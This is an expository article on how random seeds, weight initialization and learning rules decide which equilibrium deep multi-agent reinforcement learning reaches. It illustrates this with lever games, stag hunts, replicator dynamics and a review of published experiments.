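# How random seeds and initialization affect which equilibrium deep multi-agent training reaches

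## Seeds, equilibria and conventions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it learns to increase its total reward, called the return. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, so the best action for one depends on what the others have learned to do. Researchers have used it to train players of board and card games, warehouse robots, and driving policies for simulated cars.

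Many multi-agent problems have more than one stable solution. Drivers, for example, can all keep left or all keep right. When a group of agents learns from scratch, small chance events early in training can determine which solution the group reaches, so the same code can lead two groups to different ones. This matters if agents from the two groups later interact, or if one solution gives much lower rewards than the other.

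### Policies, equilibria and scores

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network that takes the observation as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each available action. A random number generator sets the network's initial weights, and training then adjusts them. Even an untrained network therefore has a policy, which often gives the actions nearly equal probabilities but slightly favors some. A run is one complete training of a group of agents, from random starting weights to final policies.

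A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, follow the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as one of several equilibria of a coordination problem. They call two conventions incompatible if placing an agent from one among agents from the other leaves the group out of equilibrium. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, define a convention more loosely as a set of policies that earn high returns with one another, which allows an agent to belong to two conventions at once.

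The usual training method is self-play, in which the agents learn together, often as copies of one network. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium. That is enough for a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as Go, because every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same result against any opponent. Cooperative games lack this guarantee, so it matters which equilibrium the agents learn. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights in the direction that raises the return, have been proved to converge once they are near a stable equilibrium. But as Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, this local convergence does not determine which equilibrium a run reaches. That depends largely on which basin of attraction (the set of starting points from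 which learning ends at a given equilibrium) the run begins in.

Two scores make the problem visible. The self-play score is the return that agents earn with the partners they trained with. The cross-play score is the return they earn with partners from a different run. For a two-player game, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write J(π¹, π²) for the expected return of a first player using policy π¹ and a second player using π². The cross-play score of runs A and B is then

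XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A¹, B²) + J(B¹, A²) ],

which pairs the first player of each run with the second player of the other. With S runs, all the pairings fill an S × S table. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, everything else is cross-play, and the difference between the two averages measures how far the agents rely on habits that a stranger does not share. Success with such a stranger, with no time to adapt, goes by the name of zero-shot coordination.

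### What a seed controls

A seed is the starting number that determines the sequence a computer's random number generator produces. A training program uses that sequence to set the starting weights, pick the exploratory actions agents try during learning, determine any chance events in the environment, and select and order the stored experiences the network learns from at each update. Two runs with different seeds normally differ in all of these, so a difference in outcome does not by itself show that the starting weights caused it.

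Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the sources of randomness separately. They trained a single agent on Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and built a version of the program that controlled every source of randomness. Then they let one source vary at a time and trained five networks for 20 million time steps in each case.

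| What varied among the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Order of training data | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 12.4% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 37.7% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |

The ranking is not very reliable. Each row has only five runs, and the environment row comes from a harder version of the game, in which the previous action repeats a quarter of the time. The spread from starting weights differed significantly from the spread from GPU arithmetic, at the lenient 10% level, but not from the spread due to exploration. The results do show that any one source of randomness was enough to make runs diverge. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a cascade in which a small difference in behaviour changes the experience the agent collects, which changes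 what it learns, which changes its behaviour further. With several learners, a change in one agent's behaviour also changes the experience of the others.

Unlike the other rows, the GPU row comes from five runs that shared every seed. Graphics processors split a calculation into many parallel parts, and by default some operations can combine the parts in a different order each time, so rounding makes the results differ in the last digits. PyTorch, the software library used in the experiment, has a setting that forces a fixed order, and with it on, the five runs were identical. However, the same deterministic program gave a different learning curve on another computer.

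So a seed does not fully determine a run. Rounding errors might also change which equilibrium a group reaches, but a one-player game cannot show whether they do. In Breakout, the errors took tens of thousands of steps to change a single choice of action. A group that has settled on a convention by then will probably keep it despite the errors, but they might still affect which convention an undecided group reaches.

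### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest example of training runs whose agents succeed with partners from their own run but fail with partners from other runs. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff; otherwise they get nothing. The payoff is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Every match is an equilibrium, even on the 0.9 lever, because a player who alone switches to another lever gets nothing.

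Suppose the first player pulls lever k with probability pₖ, the second pulls it with probability qₖ, and the reward when both pull it is rₖ. The expected return is the sum of rₖpₖqₖ over all ten levers, so lever k is worth rₖqₖ to the first player, which is its reward times the chance that the partner pulls it. When both players start out nearly indifferent, each 1.0 lever is worth about 0.10 and the 0.9 lever about 0.09. If random initialization makes the second player slightly favour lever 4, one of the 1.0 levers, with probability 0.11, that lever is worth a little more to the first player than the rest, and the first player shifts towards it. This raises its value to the second player, and both end up pulling lever 4 every time. For the players to settle on the 0.9 lever in the same way, the partner would initially have to favour it over each other lever by more than a ninth.

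Self-play therefore reaches a score of 1.0, on a lever that the starting tilt selected. The nine good levers are interchangeable, so each should come up equally often over many runs. Two separate runs then choose the same lever with probability 1/9, which gives an expected cross-play score of about 0.11. When Hu and colleagues trained 30 seeds, self-play earned the full 1.0 in training but failed with independently trained partners. They computed the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from sampled play, so the starting policy was the only source of randomness in the self-play result, with no contribution from exploration or data order. Other-Play, the training method they propose, settles on the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that two strangers can both single out.

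The figure of 1/9 assumes that random initialization produces a distribution of initial policies that treats the good levers alike. In general, if a share sₖ of runs ends on lever k, the probability that two runs agree is the sum of the squared shares. An initialization scheme that favoured lever 1 would make separate runs agree more often, even though the agents had learned nothing more about the game.

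Neural networks show the same pattern in a task with movement. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, trained pairs of agents to meet at any one of four equally good landmarks on a circle. They trained 20 policies, in five batches of four that differed only by seed, and ran each policy for 20 episodes with a copy of itself. The pairs always met. Seven policies met most often at West, six at South, four at East and three at North. Thirteen of the 20 went to the same landmark every time, and the other seven split their meetings between two. A batch of four covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one batch all four policies chose West.

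These results are consistent with each seed settling on one of the four landmarks independently and with equal probability, which is a simpler explanation than the collapse onto a few conventions that Teiletche and colleagues describe. Under that explanation, four seeds would cover 2.73 landmarks on average, and all four would agree in at least one of five batches about one time in thirteen. Of the 190 possible pairs among the 20 policies, 45 share a favourite landmark, or 24%, against the 25% expected from even draws. Twenty policies are too few to rule out a mild bias towards West, but the results can be explained without one. Four seeds will often miss a convention that a fifth would have reached.

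### Three meanings of variance across seeds

Papers often summarize a set of runs with a mean return and a spread around it, so "variance across seeds" can refer to three very different situations.

Training runs can earn equal returns yet settle on incompatible conventions. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained ten agents to drive around a small grid, with +1 for reaching a goal and −5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 runs, two conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right. Agents did well with their own group and worse when placed among nine drivers that followed the other convention. Because both conventions earn high returns, the spread of self-play scores reflects almost none of this variance. When many conventions are possible, agents from separate runs can be almost unable to coordinate. In another of their tasks, a speaker must name one of three landmarks using an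 alphabet of 20 symbols, which allows at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages, and speakers and listeners from separate runs did poorly together.

**Seeds can lead to different returns when the equilibria differ in value.** The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which takes one. Suppose each hunter gets 4 for a shared stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, 3 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and 2 if both hunt hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, the expected return is 4p for stag and 2 + p for hare, so stag is better only when p exceeds 2/3. Returns tend towards 4 in runs where both players start above this threshold, and towards 2 in runs where both start below it. If initialization puts half the runs in each group, the returns are bimodal, and no run ends up near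 their average of 3.

Every random initialization may also lead to the same equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a grid version of Stag Hunt in which plants are worth 1 and a jointly caught stag is worth 5 to each player. None of their ordinary training runs reached joint hunting. To get agents that hunted, they had to change the rewards, making plants worthless and giving a reward of 0.1 for a solitary attempt on the stag. Agreement across seeds is therefore no evidence that a game has a single equilibrium.

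Returns can also differ across seeds because some runs have failed or not finished, in which case a second equilibrium need not exist. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), a study of agents competing for territory, reports win rates from 55.7% to 93.9% across ten seeds after 12,000 episodes, but the two weakest seeds were still improving at that point. Slow learning therefore seems likelier than a second equilibrium, though only longer training could confirm it. A run can also stop improving without having reached an equilibrium. In the traffic game, agents were liable to get stuck never moving until Lerer and Peysakhovich phased in the collision penalty over the first 400,000 episodes. A group of parked cars is stable under training, but it is hardly an equilibrium, because a single driver who learned to steer around the others would collect goals.

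Unfinished learning is easy to confuse with a choice among conventions. Teiletche and colleagues apply the label "collapse" both to their landmark results and to 20 self-play policies for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Eight of the 20 policies never started the pot, and serving made up roughly 0% of the cooking actions in all 20. The Overcooked result looks much more like unfinished learning.

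Following the definition of equilibrium, one can test a run by freezing every policy but one and continuing to train that one. If its return rises, the run had not reached an equilibrium. If its return doesn't rise, the run may still not be at an equilibrium, because the training method may have failed again to find an improvement that exists. Wolski and colleagues use a cruder check in their cross-play tests. They trained 22 versions of one program with eight seeds each and discarded the 11 versions whose average self-play score fell below a threshold, so that low cross-play scores would reflect miscoordination rather than incompetence. Because this filter used averages, it could miss individual failures. In one of the versions they kept, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest.

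## Mathematical analysis of how the starting point selects an equilibrium

In a game with two players and two actions each, a policy is a single probability, so a pair of starting policies is a point in a square. For some learning rules, we can calculate exactly where learning leads from each point. The square divides into basins of attraction, one for each stable equilibrium, and the curve between two basins is called the basin boundary, or separatrix. With more players or actions, the boundary is a surface in a higher-dimensional space.

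If training is deterministic after initialization, the share of runs that reach a given equilibrium is the probability that the starting policies fall in its basin of attraction. That probability depends on the shape of the basin, which the game and the learning rule determine, and on the distribution of starting policies, which depends on how the program draws its initial weights.

### A stag hunt worked through

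In one stag hunt, a player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other player does too and 0 otherwise, while a player who hunts hare always gets 3. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average, so it is better than hunting hare when p is above 3/4. The threshold in the previous section's stag hunt was 2/3. Besides the two stable equilibria, where both players hunt stag or both hunt hare, there is a third in which each player hunts stag with probability 3/4, which makes the other indifferent between stag and hare.

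Write p₁ and p₂ for the two players' chances of hunting stag. A standard model of learning is replicator dynamics, which biologists first used for evolving populations: an action becomes more common at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In this game it gives

dp₁/dt = p₁(1 − p₁)(4p₂ − 3),  dp₂/dt = p₂(1 − p₂)(4p₁ − 3).

The same equations describe agents that learn by natural policy gradient in very small steps and have softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, whereas the ordinary gradient measures it by how much it changes the underlying scores.

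If both probabilities start above 3/4, both rise and the players end up hunting stag. If both start below 3/4, both fall. The case is harder when one starts above and the other below, because the higher probability falls while the lower one rises. The outcome then depends on which crosses 3/4 first.

To find the boundary, divide one equation by the other, which removes time, and collect the terms for each player:

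(4p₁ − 3)/(p₁(1 − p₁)) dp₁ = (4p₂ − 3)/(p₂(1 − p₂)) dp₂.

Integrating both sides shows that the ratio of p₁³(1 − p₁) to p₂³(1 − p₂) stays constant during learning. The exponents 3 and 1 come from the mixed equilibrium, in which stag and hare have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. Panageas and Piliouras (2014) give a general version of this conservation law for networks of coordination games in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*.

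Starting points on the boundary lead to the mixed equilibrium, where the ratio is 1. The boundary therefore satisfies

p₁³(1 − p₁) = p₂³(1 − p₂).

The diagonal p₁ = p₂ also solves this equation, but runs that start on it move away from the mixed equilibrium. The boundary is the other branch, which goes from the corner (1, 0) to the corner (0, 1) and crosses the diagonal only at (3/4, 3/4).

If player 1 starts at 0.9, the boundary lies at p₂ ≈ 0.54. From (0.9, 0.6), p₂ reaches 3/4 when p₁ has fallen only to about 0.86, so both players are above the threshold and end up hunting stag every time. From (0.9, 0.5), p₁ drops to 3/4 when p₂ has reached only about 0.62, and both end up hunting hare. Lowering the starting value of p₂ by 0.1 therefore reduces each player's final payoff from 4 to 3.

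If initialization drew both probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, training would reach the stag equilibrium in 3/4 − 3π/16 of runs, or 16.1%. Panageas and Piliouras get 26.4% with a threshold of 2/3. They also prove, for a class of games that includes these, that the starting points leading to unstable equilibria have zero total area. Random initialization will therefore practically never lead to the mixed equilibrium, even though it is a Nash equilibrium like the other two.

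A uniform start does not always favour the poorer outcome. In one family of coordination games, the best equilibrium can have an arbitrarily higher payoff than the worst, yet Panageas and Piliouras find that the best possible payoff is only 1.15 to 1.21 times the average over uniform starts. Stag does badly from a uniform start because a failed attempt at it yields so much less than hare.

### The same start under different learning rules

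The boundary also depends on how the agents learn. A policy with two actions can be stored as the probability p or as its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and following the ordinary gradient of the return gives different dynamics in each case. With probabilities, p₁ changes at a rate proportional to 4p₂ − 3, and the boundary is the straight line p₁ + p₂ = 3/2. With log-odds, the factor p₁(1 − p₁) from the replicator equation is squared. The table compares the results for the stag hunt above.

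| Learning rule | Uniform starts that reach stag | From (0.9, 0.6) | From (0.9, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient on probabilities | 12.5% | On the boundary | Hare |
| Natural gradient (replicator dynamics) | 16.1% | Stag | Hare |
| Ordinary gradient on log-odds | About 20% | Stag | Stag |

The ordinary gradient on log-odds slows any player whose policy is close to certain. From (0.9, 0.5), it slows player 1's move away from stag more than player 2's move towards it, so player 2 crosses the threshold before player 1 falls below it. Two programs could therefore start from identical policies in the same game and reach different equilibria if their update rules differ.

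### How the scale of initialization matters

Neural networks usually output scores, so a more natural model of random initialization draws log-odds. Suppose each player's starting log-odds are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the standard deviation is small, both players start near p = 1/2, as networks with small output-layer weights typically do.

From there, replicator dynamics lead to hare every time. Against a partner who chooses evenly, stag is worth 2 and hare 3, so both players move towards hare from the first step. Game theorists call the equilibrium that is best against such a partner risk-dominant, and near-even starts always reach it in symmetric games of this kind. With a standard deviation of 0.5, fewer than one run in 1,000 ends at stag, so thirty seeds would almost certainly all end at the poorer equilibrium.

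A larger standard deviation produces more runs with strong initial preferences. At a standard deviation of 1, up to 6% of runs reach stag. For larger spreads, suppose player 1 starts strongly committed to stag, with log-odds L, and player 2 to hare, with log-odds −M. Under replicator dynamics, each player's log-odds change at the rate 4p − 3, where p is the partner's chance of hunting stag. Player 2's log-odds rise at a rate of about 1 because its partner nearly always hunts stag, while player 1's fall at a rate of about 3 because its partner almost never does. Player 2 therefore changes its preference first only if M is less than a third of L.

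Now plot the two starting log-odds on a plane. Stag wins in the 90-degree quadrant where both are positive, and in a wedge of arctan(1/3), about 18.4 degrees, on each side of it. Independent normal draws with equal spread are equally likely to point in any direction, so the share of runs that reach stag tends to

(90 + 2 arctan(1/3))/360 ≈ 35%.

So even with an unlimited spread, about 65% of runs still end at hare. Large initial weights also limit exploration in practice, because an agent that starts with nearly all its probability on one action rarely tries the other.

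A larger scale does not always help, either. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026) uses a stag hunt in which each player gets 4 if both hunt stag, 3 if both hunt hare and 0 if their choices differ. With these payoffs, stag is better whenever the partner hunts it with probability above 3/7, so stag is risk-dominant, although the paper describes hare that way. Runs that start with near-even probabilities all lead to stag, and a wider spread of starting points would only add runs that end at hare.

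Scale has no such effect when the equilibria are interchangeable. In the lever game with only two levers, A and B, each worth 1, the replicator equation for player 1 is dp₁/dt = p₁(1 − p₁)(2p₂ − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are now the players' chances of choosing A. The boundary is the line p₁ + p₂ = 1. An exactly even start lies on this line, so the slightest disturbance decides the outcome. If initialization is symmetric between A and B, half the runs end at each, whether the starting weights are large or small.

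Smaller initial weights delay the players' settling but don't change which action they settle on. Near the centre of the square, the tilt p₁ + p₂ − 1 grows as e^(t/2), so making the initial tilt 1,000 times smaller adds about 14 units of time. In real training, sampled experience also adds noise. Once the initial tilt is smaller than that noise, the experience is likely to determine the convention instead of the starting weights. Runs with different seeds would still reach different conventions just as often, but the differences would come from sampling.

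### What local convergence theorems guarantee

These calculations require two players, two actions and no noise. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) proves results for stochastic games, a much larger class in which any finite number of players act in a changing environment. Each episode ends at a random time, and the players update their policies between episodes.

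Here, an equilibrium π* is stable if, at every nearby set of policies π, the players' combined gradients point towards it, meaning ⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ < 0, where v(π) collects each player's gradient of its own return. Under the main theorem, policy gradient converges to a stable equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ if training starts close enough to it. The designer can make δ as small as desired by choosing small enough steps that shrink at a suitable rate. The guarantee covers the policies the agents actually play, whereas many earlier results covered only an average over training or the best policy found along the way.

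Two further theorems describe the speed of convergence. Under a stronger version of stability, when agents estimate their gradients only from the rewards of the episodes they play, their expected squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes. If the equilibrium policies are also deterministic, a modified update reaches them exactly after a finite number of steps.

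All three results depend on where learning starts. Giannou and colleagues give two reasons why they can't hold in general for every starting point. First, a game can have several equilibria, and learning can also settle into a cycle that is not an equilibrium. Second, noisy gradient estimates can push a run out of a basin, however close to the equilibrium it began, and it may never return. This second obstacle disappears only in games with enough structure for the basins to fill essentially the whole space, such as potential games, where a single function measures every player's incentive to change strategy.

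The neighbourhood in the theorem can also be much smaller than the true basin. In the stag hunt above, with the ordinary gradient on probabilities, the stability condition holds throughout a quarter-circle of radius 0.354 around the stag equilibrium. This region covers 9.8% of the square, while the basin covers 12.5%. In larger games these figures are unknown, so the theorem gives no estimate of how many of a hundred seeds will reach a given equilibrium.

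### Basin-entry probability

Shcherbinin and colleagues address that open question by defining a measurable quantity, the basin-entry probability. They first choose a target set of equilibria, such as those with the highest payoff. The basin-entry probability is the chance that, after a fixed number of updates, the policies lie in a region around the target where local theory guarantees convergence. It depends on the starting distribution and the noise in training, so it describes a whole training procedure and not just a game.

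Their main experiment tests whether a different update can raise this probability. Ordinary policy gradient treats the other agents' policies as fixed. The alternative, an existing algorithm called Meta-MAPG, computes how all the agents' policies would change over several future updates and adjusts the current policy accordingly. It adds two terms to the ordinary gradient, which account for how an agent's current policy affects its own later learning (the own-learning term) and that of the other agents (the peer-learning term).

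The stag hunt above shows why the peer-learning term could help. When a player hunts stag more often, the partner has more reason to do the same, and a partner who hunts stag never lowers the player's return. The term therefore pushes towards stag from every starting point.

Shcherbinin and colleagues tested a 21 × 21 grid of starting policies in their own stag hunt. Cooperation, meaning joint stag hunting, was the outcome for 27.0% of starts with ordinary policy gradient and 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. Of the 441 starting points, 72 switched from usually failing to cooperate to usually cooperating, and none switched the other way. The gains were concentrated along the basin boundary for ordinary policy gradient, where a small push can change the outcome.

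They then ran 100 seeds with each correction added separately, in the stag hunt and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate. The table gives the share of runs that ended in cooperation, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Update | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% (19.3–36.4) | 8% (4.1–15.0) |
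| With own-learning term | 27% (19.3–36.4) | 8% (4.1–15.0) |
| With peer-learning term | 42% (32.8–51.8) | 32% (23.7–41.7) |
| With both | 42% (32.8–51.8) | 37% (28.2–46.8) |

The peer-learning term seems to account for nearly all of the improvement. The stag hunt intervals overlap slightly, but every method used the same 100 seeds, so a seed-by-seed comparison would be a sharper test. The grid result, with no losses, also supports a real effect, as does a control experiment. Shcherbinin and colleagues increased the learning rate of ordinary policy gradient to match the size of Meta-MAPG's early updates, but it still reached cooperation in only 27.2% of cases, against 43.3% for Meta-MAPG. Strengthening the correction raised Meta-MAPG's share to 62.8% at the highest setting.

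The peer-learning term does not vanish at an equilibrium, so leaving it on can shift the point where learning stops. Shcherbinin and colleagues propose switching it off once the policies have entered the right basin. Over 80 seeds, 42.5% of runs reached cooperation with this schedule, compared with 41.25% when the term stayed on and 31.25% without it. The first two figures are too close to show a practical benefit from switching the term off.

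The accompanying proof shows only that a correction pointing locally towards the target enlarges the region where convergence is certain. This region can be much smaller than the basin, so the basin itself might not grow. The proof also assumes an equilibrium with finite parameters, but the experiment stores policies as log-odds, which would have to be infinite for agents to hunt stag every time. In a different result, Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that examples of an existing convention enlarge its basin.

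The results with neural networks were much less clear. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on an Overcooked kitchen in which a counter separates the two cooks, so neither can make soup alone. They ran each method with 25 seeds and a million training steps. The median return was zero for every method. The peer-learning version had the highest mean, 4.77, but one seed had a return of 117, and the mean of the other 24 was about 0.1. Ordinary training had a mean of 3.10, with four seeds scoring between 3 and 34.5. Switching the correction off halfway through produced no successful runs.

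These results do not show that the correction helps neural networks, and the zero-return runs may not have finished learning. Each method began from the same weights for a given seed, so Shcherbinin and colleagues attribute differences at a fixed seed to the method. A single exceptional run doesn't support that attribution, because any change in the update can start the cascade that Nagarajan and colleagues described. Their other neural tests did not separate the methods either. Every run succeeded in one navigation task, every run failed in a communication task, and every run ended in mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

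### Noise during training

With noise, a starting point near the boundary no longer has a single destination. It has some probability of reaching each equilibrium, and the probabilities change gradually across the boundary instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe training in this way, as a coupled stochastic system. In simplified form, the parameters θ of two agents change at update h according to

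θ¹(h+1) = g¹(θ¹(h), θ²(h)) + noise,  θ²(h+1) = g²(θ¹(h), θ²(h)) + noise.

The functions g¹ and g² represent the learning rules, and the system is coupled because each function depends on both agents' parameters. The noise combines all randomness that enters after initialization.

They compared replicator dynamics with several learning algorithms in small games. Simple learners with very small steps mostly followed the predicted paths. Deep Q-learners, which train a network to estimate the value of each action, sometimes did not. In a prisoner's dilemma, deep Q-learners that usually took the highest-valued action and otherwise acted at random ended at one of two fixed points.

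In the printed payoffs for this game, two players who choose C get 1 each, and two who choose D get 3 each. If one chooses C and the other D, the C player gets 5 and the D player gets 0. C is therefore better whatever the other player does, so the labels for cooperation and defection appear to be reversed. With the labels corrected, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Repetition does not add a cooperative equilibrium for agents that cannot remember earlier rounds, because they cannot punish defection later.

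The two fixed points are clusters in the space of the agents' parameters, and different parameters can produce the same behaviour, so the points are not two Nash equilibria in the usual sense. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Individual Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025), gives stronger evidence of different behaviour. In that version, agents that chose actions with probabilities based on each action's estimated value mostly defected, but some runs ended near the opposite corner, where both cooperate. Under replicator dynamics, this cannot happen from any start in which both players sometimes defect. It may have happened here because the agents stopped trying defection before they had learned its value.

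Their method pools the later part of training across seeds to estimate a stationary distribution, the long-run distribution of the parameters. This is a problem if each run stays in one basin, because the pooled distribution then describes the set of runs but no individual run. With 8 seeds, they report a larger spread for the stag hunt (0.553) than for the prisoner's dilemma (0.102), but a single measure of spread cannot distinguish two tight clusters from one wide one.

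### When noise removes the effect of the start

Enough noise can move a group back and forth between basins, and the starting point then eventually stops mattering. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions for this. The noise must affect every agent's learning and give each agent a positive probability of moving from any policy to any other in a finite number of updates. The environment must also allow movement between all its states. The long-run distribution of policies is then unique and independent of the initial policies, even in the limit as the noise approaches zero. If only one agent's learning is noisy, its own initial policy stops mattering, but the others' may still matter.

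In one example, an agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a Q-learner. If the Q-learner is greedy, meaning it always takes the action it currently values most, its initial values limit what the agent can achieve. For some initial values, the agent can do no better than the mutual-defection payoff of −2 per round. If the Q-learner keeps trying every action but gradually becomes greedy, the agent's best achievable result does not depend on the Q-learner's initial values.

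The stag hunt suggests that exploration of this kind by all agents is not enough for Kim and colleagues' general result, although they say it is. Suppose both players have settled on hare, and in round t each tries stag independently with probability 1/t. Each will try stag infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But they try it together with probability only 1/t², and these probabilities add up to about 1.6, so they eventually stop trying it together. A player who tries stag alone gets nothing and learns only to prefer hare. The starting point stops mattering only if exploration fades slowly enough for the whole group to keep moving between equilibria.

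Even noise that never fades can take a very long time to have this effect. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) builds on log-linear learning, a classical model in which one randomly chosen player at a time revises its action. The player picks each action with probability proportional to ε raised to minus the payoff, so a small ε makes mistakes rare. In the stag hunt above, with ε = 0.01, the players leave the stag equilibrium after about 200 revisions on average, but need about two million to leave hare. In the very long run, they spend 10,000 times as long at hare as at stag, wherever they started. A run of 10,000 revisions that begins at hare will almost certainly end there.

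Removing the seed's influence does not by itself produce a good outcome, since the noise in this example favours the equilibrium with the lower payoff. Zhang and colleagues show that which equilibrium is selected depends on the learning rule. Some classical rules favour the outcome with the highest total payoff, for instance by making players experiment freely when they are dissatisfied with their returns and rarely otherwise. Zhang and colleagues extend these rules to stochastic games by applying them in each state, using the estimated long-term value of each combination of actions in place of an immediate payoff. Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, study a version of Q-learning with a constant exploration rate. They find that high exploration leads to a single fixed point from any start, while low exploration leaves several, and the start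 determines which one is reached.

### From small games to large networks

None of this theory gives a way to calculate how often a large network will reach a particular equilibrium. When each player has two actions, a single number describes each player's policy, so the basins can be drawn. A network can have millions of weights, and many different settings of those weights give the same policy. Its starting distribution is also harder to describe than a pair of independent normal draws. Because the same weights determine behaviour in every situation, an initial preference in one situation may come with related preferences in others, and an update made in one can change behaviour in all of them.

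A more basic limitation of the convergence theorems is that Giannou and colleagues assume each agent has a separate set of action probabilities for every state, and leave neural networks to future work. Under their assumptions, if no player's gradient points to an improvement, the policies form an equilibrium. With neural networks, training can stop at policies that are not an equilibrium, because a player could do better with a different policy but no small change in its network's weights leads towards it.

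Practical training also differs from the equations in ways that can move a basin boundary. Updates have a finite size, and most programs use optimizers that rescale them according to past gradients. The comparison of learning rules above suggests that such details can change the outcome even when the starting policies are identical. Training also ends after a limited number of updates, possibly before results about its long-run limit become relevant.

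The small games yield two predictions that experiments on networks can test. If runs miss a better equilibrium because all the starting policies are nearly uniform, a wider starting distribution should let some runs reach it. If the equilibria are interchangeable, changing the scale of the starting distribution should leave the share of runs that reach each one roughly the same. Both tests should vary the initial weights while keeping the game, the learning rule and the length of training fixed.

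## Experiments that change initial weights, values or data

Nobody appears to have tested the two predictions from the small games directly on networks by changing the scale of the starting weights and counting how many runs reach each equilibrium. One multi-agent comparison of Xavier and orthogonal initialization, in the card game Yokai, used cross-play scores. Other evidence is less direct. Single-agent studies have measured how starting weights affect the first policy, and multi-agent researchers have set agents' initial values by hand or trained agents on examples of an existing convention.

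### From random weights to a starting policy

A policy network turns an observation into action probabilities in stages. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant called a bias to each result, and passes the results through a curve such as tanh, which squeezes them between −1 and 1. The output layer gives each action a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If h(x) is the list of values in the last hidden layer for observation x, and wₖ holds the output weights for action k, then with zero biases

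probability of j / probability of k = exp[(wⱼ − wₖ) · h(x)].

A weight scheme is the rule for drawing a network's initial weights. Glorot initialization, also called Xavier, draws each weight independently, with a variance that depends on the size of the layer. Orthogonal initialization draws a matrix whose rows or columns are at right angles and have equal length. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the defaults in a popular implementation of PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. The hidden layers get orthogonal weights with a scale of √2, the biases start at zero, and the policy's output layer has a scale of 0.01.

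That last number strongly affects the starting distribution. Suppose there are two actions and the last hidden layer has 64 tanh units. Then h(x) has length at most 8 and wⱼ − wₖ has length 0.014, so the log-odds can't exceed 0.113 in magnitude. Whatever the seed, both actions start with probabilities between 47% and 53%, and usually within one percentage point of 50%. With a scale of 1, starting probabilities of 20% or 80% would be quite possible.

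Initial policies this close to even all lead to hare in the stag hunt with a threshold of 3/4, unless noise during training changes the outcome. But the seed can still determine which of the equal levers the agents settle on.

Small initial weights in the output layer became standard because they speed up learning. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated locomotion tasks while varying more than 50 design choices. They recommend making the initial weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller, so that the first actions hardly depend on the observation. On the Humanoid task, this change alone raised performance by 66%. The initialization scheme otherwise made little difference, although two variants of He initialization did worse. But these were single-agent tasks, and the score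 measured how quickly agents learned. In a game with several equilibria, small last-layer weights also remove most of the variety among starting policies.

*PolicyFlow* (2026) compared three initialization schemes on a simulated four-legged robot and got the best results from Glorot weights with an output layer of zeros. In a softmax policy, an output layer of zeros gives every seed the same uniform starting policy. If two such players learned the lever game from exact gradients, the nine good levers would stay tied. The players would abandon the 0.9 lever, spread their choices evenly over the rest, and choose the same lever one time in nine. Only sampled experience or rounding errors could break the tie, so the seed would no longer affect the outcome through the starting policy.

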